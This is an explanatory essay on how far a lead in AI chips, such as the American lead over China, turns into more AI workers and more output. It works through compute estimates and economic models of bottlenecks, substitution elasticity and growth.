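# How bottlenecks limit the value of additional AI workers

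## The argument that more chips mean more AI workers

An AI worker is one running copy of an AI model that does work a person could do at a computer, such as writing code, reading contracts or planning an experiment. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows, and each copy takes up part of a specialized chip while it runs. Engineers call the computing power that runs trained models inference compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used for training. A company's or country's deployed AI workforce is all the copies it can run at one time.

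The link between chips and the number of AI copies matters in the dispute over American export restrictions. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chinese models had nevertheless come close to American ones on standard tests by early 2025, and some observers took this as proof that the restrictions had failed. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary for the American policy research organization RAND, Lennart Heim replied that a country with few chips can still devote enough of them to one flagship project to train a competitive model, but cannot run that model everywhere. Heim described AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on compute. With roughly ten times China's compute, Heim argued, the United States could use proportionally more of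 them in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research, and the productivity gains would add to national power over time.

People still make this argument. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith told the US Senate's banking committee that compute was likely to be the "decisive factor" in the competition with China. The argument has two steps, which need different kinds of evidence. The first step, that more chips mean more AI workers, is mostly arithmetic. The second, that more AI workers mean greater economic and national strength, holds only if the tenth copy of an AI worker is worth about as much as the first.

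### How large the American lead is

Most counts give a ratio lower than Heim's factor of ten, including a chart in Heim's own article that gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of 500 large systems built since 2019. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected the number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025. The newest estimate is from October 2026, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI, which used customs records to work out where the chips sold since 2022 had ended up.

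| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 | RAND |
| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Number of AI chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 | CSIS |
| Compute by country of destination | 72% | 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |

The three-to-one ratio is the least useful of these because it counts all chips equally. More than half of the Chinese total are chips that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, weakened to comply with export rules. CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in the number of chips.

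Counting chips by owner pushes the ratio the other way. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies held about 71%. That ratio of fourteen to one leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, and adding it to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to roughly nine to one. Chinese firms also rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Virginia, as Feith pointed out to the senators, so a count by location or by owner overstates the American lead in the compute each side can use.

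Seven to one is a fair central figure for 2026. The ratio may grow, since Feith cited estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity this year as the United States. How much it grows depends on what China can still import, smuggle or rent.

### From chips to workers

Turning a stock of chips into a number of workers takes one line of arithmetic:

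*AI workers = chips × share in use × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker*

Language models read and write in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides most of the inputs for the following example. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Suppose they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on requests typical of coding agents, with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They would produce about 6 billion output tokens a second, or 1,765 per chip. Epoch AI assumes that 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users will accept, and we can use the same speed for one AI worker.

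Only some chips are available for this work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of some 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million, or 80%, were running, assuming installation takes three months. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference and the rest for training and experiments. Multiplying 80% by 44% gives the share available, about 35%. The number of AI workers that could run at once is then 3.4 million × 0.35 × 1,765 ÷ 35, or 60 million.

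A measurement supports the example's implied figure of about 50 workers per chip. NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for its GB300, a Blackwell model, at 30 tokens a second. The figure comes from a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents until the hardware can no longer keep up.

The other numbers in the estimate are much less certain. The amount of material each worker processes at once matters most, because the chip rereads its stored record of that material for every new token. The same chips could run 200 million workers with 8,000 tokens of input each, but only 5 million with 128,000, which a long programming session easily reaches. The figure for the share of chips in use applies one company's split to the whole world, and many chips are used to rank advertisements and videos.

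A running copy of a model may do more or less work than one person. At 35 tokens a second, it writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do as much software work as a person does in an eight-hour day. One copy running around the clock would therefore do the work of 0.4 to 4 programmers, on tasks that it can do. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

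Heim's argument depends on the ratio between two countries, not the absolute number, so most of these unknowns cancel if both run similar models on similar tasks, but differences in the age of their chips do not. The test that gave 57.5 agents on a GB300 gave 1.4 on the older H200, a 41-fold difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the GB200, which is closely related to the GB300, as having only two and a half times the H200's rated computing power. The US government cleared the H200 for sale to China in December 2025.

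Some of that gap comes from the set-up. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, explains in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) that Nvidia tuned the newer system itself while the testers configured the H200, so the H200 may have more room to improve. But even a tenfold improvement would leave it at a quarter of the newer chip's capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Venkat Somala's earlier claim in *Ban the H20* that a chip one generation old might keep 60% to 70% of current performance at running models, because memory rather than raw computation limits speed. Somala also argued that a thirtyfold Chinese advantage in software efficiency would outweigh a fifteenfold disadvantage in hardware. That would be true if the software stayed in China, but Chinese developers publish many of their most efficient models, so Americans can run them too. The Nvidia test used one of these models,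 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

So the number of AI workers is not proportional to compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6 times. Whoever holds the newest chips gains more workers than one would expect from compute alone. Although Heim's figure of a tenfold lead looks too high for compute, the lead in workers could well be more than tenfold.

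### Why ten times the workers may not do ten times the work

How much those workers add is a harder question. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed, its marginal value. For most inputs, marginal value falls as the quantity grows, and how fast it falls depends on the complements, which are the other things that make the input useful. Heim's examples depend on many complements. Drug discovery needs laboratories and patients as well as ideas, logistics needs trucks and ports, and industrial robotics needs factories. A complement is a bottleneck when it is so scarce that it, rather than the supply of AI workers, limits output. More AI workers then add little until the complement becomes less scarce.

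How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, as when good simulations let a chemist skip most of the bench work. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however abundant the other becomes. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI workers and laboratories in general, and much of the disagreement over Heim's conclusion comes from different guesses about it.

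The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, although factories have become far more productive. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. The Baumol effect is the tendency of slow-improving activities to take a growing share of spending and to determine how fast the whole economy grows. If AI makes programming nearly free, programming becomes a small part of everyone's costs, and further savings on it make little difference. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about computers. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls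 such steps weak links and expects AI to speed up growth greatly only after it has automated the vast majority of them.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes the same problem. If nothing can speed up a quarter of a job, the whole job can go at most four times faster, however many workers take on the rest. Speeding up the other three-quarters tenfold makes the whole job 3.1 times faster, and speeding them up a hundredfold makes it 3.9 times faster. If the difference between those two cases comes from a tenfold lead in AI workers, that lead makes the whole job only about 26% faster.

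Amdahl's law describes how much faster extra workers can finish a single job. A defender of Heim can fairly reply that a country with ten times as many AI workers will take on ten times as many jobs, but this works only where the other inputs those jobs need grow too. That may be true of software. Ten drug programs, however, need ten times as much laboratory time as one, and ten groups of patients.

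### What limits the copies, and what limits their value

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person, and asked what would still hold them back. He compared the situation to that of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

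Amodei lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, animals take time to age, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has produced a result. Second, the necessary data may be unavailable. Particle physicists, for example, have too few accelerator measurements to choose among their many theories. Third, some systems are chaotic, so even a much better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials, the behavior of governments and users' reluctance to change their habits. The fifth factor is physical law, which sets limits such as the minimum energy a computation requires.

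Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first and to ease as AI workers find ways around them, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. In biology, Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. As evidence, Amodei points out that the same few people make such discoveries repeatedly, and that the discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. This is good reason to think that insight was scarce, but weaker reason to expect much from the millionth copy of one model, which may overlook the same things as the copies before it.

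Nearly everything on Amodei's list limits what a copy adds once it is running, while chips and electricity determine how many copies can run. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents out of 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. A typical mix of Nvidia chips gets about 945 per megawatt, by the figures in Epoch AI's documentation, so the same power supply supports about twice the compute. Export controls can reduce the number of Chinese AI workers, but not the number of Chinese factories, laboratories or engineers. A country with few copies and many of these complements should get more out of each copy than a country with the opposite mix.

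AI research does not fit this division neatly. Its experiments consist largely of training and testing models, which requires the same chips that run the AI workers. A company that starts more copies therefore leaves them less compute for experiments.

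## Production models: how fast the value of extra copies falls

Economists use production functions, formulas that turn quantities of inputs into a quantity of output, to work out what happens when one input grows and the others don't. Most models of AI use a version with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, in which one input stays equally easy to swap for another however much of each there is. Robert Solow introduced the two-input form in 1956 and Kenneth Arrow and colleagues expanded it in 1961, according to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), long before anyone needed an economics of software. With AI labor as one input and everything else as the other, the formula is:

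*Y = [s·X^r + (1 − s)·K^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ*

Y is output. X is the amount of AI labor, which equals the number of copies if all are equally able. K is all other inputs, such as factories, laboratories, electricity, permits and human decisions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines r, which is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes X^s·K^(1−s), the Cobb–Douglas form.) The weight s measures how much AI labor matters at the starting point. If we set X, K and Y to 1 at that point and buyers pay for each input according to its marginal value, s is also AI labor's cost share, its fraction of total spending.

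Doubling both X and K doubles Y, so increasing both together doesn't reduce the value of an extra copy. That value falls only when the number of copies grows faster than K.

The marginal value of a copy follows in two steps. Raising both sides to the power r gives Y^r = s·X^r + (1 − s)·K^r. Differentiating with respect to X, with K fixed, gives r·Y^(r−1)·dY = r·s·X^(r−1)·dX, and since 1 − r equals 1/σ, this rearranges to:

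*marginal value of a copy = dY/dX = s·(Y/X)^(1/σ)*

Y/X is output per copy, which falls as copies multiply. σ determines how much this fall reduces the marginal value of a copy. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so halving output per copy cuts the marginal value by 75%. When σ is 2, the exponent is one-half, and the same halving cuts it by about 30%.

### Ten times the copies

About two-thirds of American GDP goes to labor. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that half of this pays for cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do at a computer. On that assumption, s is one-third. In our example, K stays at 1 while X rises from 1 to 10.

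| σ | Output after the increase | Fall in the marginal value of a copy | Output with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1,200-fold | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 49-fold | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 9.8-fold | 3.38 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.6-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 2.96 | 1.8-fold | no limit |

Even when AI labor replaces other inputs easily, ten times as many copies produce slightly less than three times the output, because the copies initially did only a third of the work. The value of one more copy differs greatly between the rows. At a σ of 2, it falls by less than half. At 0.5, it falls to 1/49 of its original value, and at 0.3 it falls to almost nothing.

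For the row with a value of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(s/X + 1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with a share of cost in place of a share of time.

The same numbers show how much more of everything else a country would need to make up for having fewer copies. Suppose one country has ten times as many AI workers as another. At a σ of 0.5, the country with fewer copies matches the other's output if it has 82% more of all other inputs. It needs 3.2 times as much of them at a σ of 1, and 4.3 times as much at a σ of 2. A tenfold lead in copies therefore helps in every case, but at low values of σ a rival with more factories, laboratories and skilled people could plausibly offset it.

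AI labor's share of spending offers a rough check on which row is realistic. If σ is 0.5, that share falls from 33% to 5% as copies multiply tenfold, because their price drops faster than their number rises. If σ is 2, it climbs to 61%. Jones and Tonetti look at computers, whose power has grown by many orders of magnitude. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The long decline is what we would expect if σ were below 1. But people were also handing new tasks to computers, as the earlier rise suggests. This pushes the share up and makes σ hard to estimate from this series alone.

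### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, r is negative, so X^r shrinks towards zero as X grows. Once that term has vanished, no further copies can help, and output is stuck at (1 − s)^(1/r), which is the same as:

*ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

Jones and Tonetti derive this result for an economy with many tasks. They assume that AI performs one group of tasks infinitely well and leave the rest unchanged. Every task in their model is a weak link, so the unchanged tasks limit total output.

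Their first case is software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. If software became infinitely productive tomorrow, GDP would rise by 0.7% at a σ of 0.25, by 2% at 0.5 and by 6% at 0.75. For cost shares this small, the gain is roughly σ/(1 − σ) times the share, so at 0.5 it equals the share. The reasoning behind such low figures is sensible. If a little more software could do a great deal for companies, they would already be spending much more than 2% of GDP on it.

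If cognitive work, which accounts for a third of GDP, became infinitely productive, the gains would be larger, at 14%, 50% and 238% of GDP for the same three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 because published estimates for labor and capital are mostly low. At that value, GDP rises by 19%, which the paper rounds down to 18%. This one-time increase is smaller than the total growth from a decade at an ordinary rate of 2% a year.

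How quickly the economy approaches the ceiling matters more for a contest between countries than how high the ceiling is. At a σ of 0.3, ten times as many copies already provide 99% of the gain from unlimited copies. At 0.5 they provide 86%. At either value, a country with a hundredfold lead would be hardly better off than one with a tenfold lead. At 0.75 the tenfold increase provides only 34% of the gain, and going from tenfold to a hundredfold raises output from 1.80 to 2.48 times its starting level.

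### Why intelligence might level off

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) offer a reason why σ should be below 1 for AI labor, which nothing so far has explained. Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, wanted a model that both professions could use to pinpoint where they disagree.

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Work counts as physical if someone has to be there in person, however much thinking it takes, so surgery and classroom teaching are physical. Each sector uses labor and its own kind of capital, and a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula combines their outputs. AI replaces people easily within the intelligence sector, but substitution between the sectors is hard, with an elasticity (σ) of 0.6. They argue that only physical things, such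 as an arm or an excavator's shovel, change the world, while intelligence makes them less wasteful. An excavator can move only so much earth in an hour, and a brilliant operator can get closer to that limit but cannot exceed it.

Suppose AI has taken over every task in the intelligence sector and all workers have moved to the physical one. Output is then:

*Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

where P is physical output, I is the output of the intelligence sector, τ is the weight of the physical sector and ρ plays the role of r. At a σ of 0.6, ρ is about −0.67, so the term with I fades away as AI grows and output approaches a fixed multiple of P. With the paper's baseline values, the first doubling of AI capital raises output by 37% and the tenth by about 1%. No number of doublings can raise it more than 3.2 times. The limit is proportional to P, however, so a country that doubles its physical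 output doubles the limit too.

Kording and Marinescu also include diminishing returns within the intelligence sector, where doubling AI capital yields about 92% more intelligence, but these only slow the approach to the plateau. In one simulation, AI takes five years to automate all intelligence tasks while its capital doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then flatten because output flattens. When they raise σ to 1.33, wages dip before automation is complete but then keep growing for as long as AI does, even though AI capital doubles only every two years in that run. With faster AI growth, output reaches the same plateau sooner, while a σ above 1 removes the plateau.

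The plateau thus follows from an assumption about σ. Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of it, so they took 0.6 from estimates for labor and machines in American manufacturing. They chose the weight of the physical sector to illustrate one possible path of wages, so the factor of 3.2 is an example, not a forecast.

Some of their evidence for diminishing returns is weak when applied to extra copies. For instance, a famous study of gifted children excluded two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. This is evidence about IQ tests, but it does little to help predict what a million additional researchers would find. The excavator example is a better argument, though it applies more clearly to digging and surgery than to designing a cheaper excavator.

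### Research on a fixed budget

Jones and Tonetti hold the number of people doing non-cognitive work fixed when they compute their ceiling, but a laboratory can usually do better by shifting money between tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a research group that divides a fixed budget among many tasks to make the fastest progress. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The speed of progress is a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) average of the output on every task, so low output on some tasks limits the gains from the others.

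When machines become slightly more productive, research speeds up in the short run by the percentage improvement times the machines' share of costs. Suppose machines take up a third of a laboratory's budget and become 1% more productive. They can then do the same work for about 1% less money, which saves the laboratory about a third of 1% of its total spending. It can use the savings to buy about a third of 1% more of everything.

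The model depends only on the ratio of a machine's productivity to its price, so halving the price of an AI copy has the same effect as doubling its productivity. The result therefore applies to a country with more chips, where copies should be cheaper.

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labor, which leaves at most a third for machines. If machines get a third, a 1% improvement in them speeds up research by about 0.33%, whatever the value of σ. That value matters only when improvements are large enough to change the machines' share of the budget noticeably. When σ is below 1, the share falls as machines improve. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold improvement shrinks the share from 33% to 14% and makes research 1.68 times as fast.

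Infinitely good machines would make the laboratory's research 2.25 times as fast, although Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same σ and the same cost share. The results differ because, once the machines' tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on its other tasks. It can then do 1.5 times as much of them, which raises the speedup from 1.5 to 2.25. But AI is only one kind of machine. If it can do half of the machines' tasks, and the cost of particle accelerators and buildings stays the same, the limit falls to 1.44.

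A factor of 1.44 could still matter a great deal, because it applies to the speed of progress, not the level of output. Benjamin Jones points out that productivity growth of 2.6% a year, instead of 1.8%, would multiply living standards about fifty times in 150 years. At 1.8%, they would rise about fifteenfold. This comparison assumes that the faster pace lasts. According to the paper, it may not, because the first burst of progress is larger than the lasting gain where discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, as they seem to in the economy at large and in chipmaking.

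AI speeds up progress much more when it takes over tasks that people do now. If σ is again 0.5 and AI is infinitely good at whatever it does, taking over a quarter of researchers' present tasks could make progress at most four times as fast. Taking over 90% could make it at most 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to do roughly half of what researchers do today, however good it is at those tasks. The millions of fast, Nobel-level copies that Amodei imagined would therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration in any field where more than half of the researchers' work has to happen outside a computer. Benjamin Jones expects that enormous gains are possible in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and more modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

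The economy then has to combine what all these fields produce, and there the Baumol effect adds a second set of bottlenecks.

### How far to trust the curve

The ceilings are extremely sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES formula to AI research, with equal weights for AI labor and compute. The maximum research speed is twice today's at a σ of 0.5, four times at 0.67, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91. The last two ceilings differ by a factor of 32, but no economic data can distinguish a σ of 0.83 from one of 0.91 with any confidence.

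For a tenfold increase in AI labor, the same two values of σ give speeds of 2.8 and 3.0 times today's. Much of the argument about σ concerns what happens after many more tenfold increases. If two competing countries have workforces that differ by a factor of seven or ten, the early part of the curve is the relevant one, and there it matters whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8 but hardly whether it is 0.8 or 0.9.

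Forethought also objects that researchers usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas forecasts about AI apply the formula over several orders of magnitude. This objection is stronger against the ceilings than against the table above, though even tenfold is well outside the range of the data. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies that suddenly have plenty of one input need time to find good ways to use it. Forethought also objects that the data cover more workers, not smarter ones. This matters for forecasts of superhuman AI, but less when both countries have similar models and differ mainly in how many copies they can run.

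The formula can give absurd results for some starting points. Suppose the starting point is an AI company with all of its present chips but only one researcher. With a σ of 0.5 and an s of one-third, the formula implies that an unlimited number of extra researchers could speed up the company's work by only half. Real companies with large research staffs obviously get far more done than that. If the company instead starts with its full present staff and an abacus in place of the chips, the same values imply that no amount of computing power could more than triple its progress.

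The mistake is in the value of s, the cost share at the starting point, which changes along the curve. The formula gives a sensible answer when s is calibrated properly. In the company with one researcher, a second would be very valuable and another chip would be worth nothing, so s would be close to 1. Suppose a balanced company, with an s of one-third, lost 99.9% of its researchers. At a σ of 0.5, its output would drop to 0.3% of the old level and the researchers' share would jump to 99.8%. Adding researchers could then raise output to at most 501 times that reduced level.

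This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Calculations like Forethought's treat labor and compute as about equally important to AI research today. But compute has grown much faster than research staff for over a decade, and if σ were low, extra compute should have become nearly worthless by now. It would be quite a coincidence if the two were in balance just today. Either σ is closer to 1 than the manufacturing estimates, or compute is the wrong thing to count. On the second possibility, Forethought notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments the world can run at close to full scale has fallen over the past ten years.

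The starting point matters just as much for the tenfold example, which assumed that AI copies were already doing all the cognitive work. If they instead do 1% as much of it as people do, and can replace people one for one, ten times as many copies raise the total amount of cognitive work by only 9%. Even at a σ of 0.5, the value of a copy then falls by about 11%, not 49-fold. As long as AI labor is a small addition to human labor, each new copy is worth nearly as much as the last. The value falls steeply once copies do about as much work as people, and if the estimate of tens of millions of copies, based on chip numbers, is roughly right, the leading country will reach that point first. Its rival, with fewer copies, would then gain more from each one it added.

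All of these models also work from a fixed list of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's, every task has to be something that people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and a tractor counts as a new way of doing it. Adding a new task would add another weak link and could lower output, which is an odd result when the task comes from a new product that people want. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, also objects that their model has no separate stock of digital workers and assumes that either a person or a machine does each task alone.

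Including digital workers would not by itself change the ceiling, because the calculation already gives AI infinite output on its tasks. The ceiling would rise if AI also helped people with tasks it cannot do alone. For example, if an AI worker helps an electrician diagnose faults and finish more jobs in a day, K is no longer fixed. The ceiling is proportional to K, so making all the other inputs 20% more productive raises it by 20%. If AI also keeps taking over tasks until none are left, as it does in some growth models, there is no ceiling.

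## Growth models: whether AI labor removes its own bottlenecks

A country's factories, laboratories and power stations change over ten or twenty years. AI workers can design robots, plan power lines and work out how to automate the tasks that people still do, and then K grows together with X. Economists study this with growth models, in which part of each year's output pays for the next year's machines and research.

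Several of these models build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In its model, every task is essential because σ is below 1. Machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and machines take over more tasks over time. Jones and Tonetti point out that this has two opposing effects. The existing machines are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less machinery, while people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labor. Machines can multiply much faster than people, so in the long run the concentration of labor matters more.

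If machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output, then:

*Y = L·[1/(1 − β)]^(1/(1 − σ))*

L is the number of workers and β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so handing half of the remaining tasks to machines quadruples output. Output doubles once because each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and again because half as many weak links remain. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 4% a year when σ is 0.5 and by 2.9% when σ is 0.3.

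Bottlenecks therefore slow growth without stopping it, as long as the list of human tasks keeps shrinking. Growth can explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Strictly, explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite on a definite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so this result means only that growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

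### Three endings for automation

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of past growth came from automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge when machines took over each one. In private business as a whole, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks rather than more of the old ones, which suggests that adding copies of the same AI worker would have limited value. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

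The simulations then model automation as a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Machines take over each task once they can do it more cheaply than people, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti consider three possible outcomes with σ set at 0.3.

AI may never take over some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. If these make up 5% of all tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited output on the other 95% would raise total output 3.6-fold, assuming everyone stays in their old job. If people initially did all the tasks and everyone then moved into the remaining 5%, total output would rise 72-fold. In either case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

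If machines take over every task by some date, output depends only on machines, which keep improving, and growth explodes. In between, the human share of tasks may shrink toward zero without ever reaching it. What happens then depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ. Roughly, if X is income per person and g is its initial growth rate:

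*dX/dt = g·X^Φ*

When Φ is 1, income grows at a steady rate. When it is above 1, growth speeds up as income rises, and income becomes infinite after 1/[(Φ − 1)·g] years.

Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues past patterns in private business, with machines at first taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year and Φ at 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with a constant growth rate, and the paths to the three possible endings look the same for about 75 years.

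If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, machines take over about 4% of the remaining tasks a year at first, and Φ is 2.06. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must still do some essential tasks. The simple formula predicts infinite growth in about 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow growth.

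These figures come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026. Jones and Tonetti label this version preliminary and describe the two runs as extremes. The computer run is certainly extreme, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The real economy has therefore already fallen behind it.

In the slower run, Φ is just below the threshold of 1. It would pass 1 if the long-run share of income going to machines and other capital were 38% instead of the model's 36%, and Jones and Tonetti's figure for 2023 is 42%. But with a Φ of 1.05 and growth of 2%, the explosion would still be a thousand years away. Φ has to be well above 1 to change anything this century, which requires machines to take over tasks much faster than they have in the past.

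*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which appeared a few weeks before version 0.4, criticizes the model for letting each new idea improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The model also combines AI research with all other research, so it cannot separately represent AI that improves AI. And its settings come from more than 40 years of data, although AI may change how much a given research effort yields, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

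The point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems right, but an incentive to automate a task does not guarantee success. The Baumol effect has given companies a growing reason to automate labor-intensive services for decades, yet many of those services still need about as many people as before. The critics' argument therefore depends on AI workers being better at removing such bottlenecks than human engineers have been.

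### When compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo looks mainly at the end of the process. The paper assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or its marginal value, also grows without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include energy, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both the amount of that work and its marginal value stay bounded. Examples include hospitality, crafts and, possibly, academic economics.

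This is a much broader meaning of "bottleneck" than the usual one. In the CES formula, the marginal value of a fixed input keeps rising with output even when σ is 2, so every task counts. The breadth makes Restrepo's main result easy to see. If the price of some work rises without limit, it must at some point exceed the cost of the compute that could do it, however large that cost is. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated, though people may keep some supplementary work that isn't worth the chips. Output then approaches:

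*Y = A·(Q + H) + N*

Q is the economy's compute. H is the human labor that competes with AI, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and N is what people produce in the supplementary work left to them. A is a constant, so output rises linearly with compute.

Suppose each house needs one unit of design, which takes 1 chip, and one unit of construction. As long as only people can do the construction, chips beyond those needed for design add nothing. Once AI can also do the construction, which takes 9 chips per house, 10 chips produce one house and 1,000 chips produce 100. In the version of Restrepo's transition where compute is the scarce factor, the marginal value of compute falls at first but levels off at A instead of dropping to zero.

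Heim's argument requires that a country with ten times the compute have nearly ten times the output. For physical work, Restrepo's model gives this result only if electricity and robots also increase, because it treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy and assumes that computers have machines to control.

Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research. Output then grows 1 + 1/b times as fast as compute, where b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 2 and compute grows 20% a year, output grows 30%. Growth still does not explode, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate, so faster progress never speeds up chip production.

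Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether the economy would get that far. They point out that the straight line requires output to double whenever compute and labor double. Output would not double if growth also needed scarce materials, such as rare earth minerals, that no amount of work can replace. They also doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018.

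AI compute shows no such slowdown so far. By Epoch AI's count, it grew 2.6-fold in the past year. But much of the past increase came from higher spending, and spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy forever. Thompson and colleagues add that even where AI can do a task, it may cost far more than a person. They cite a computer vision study which found that people would remain cheaper for decades on some tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

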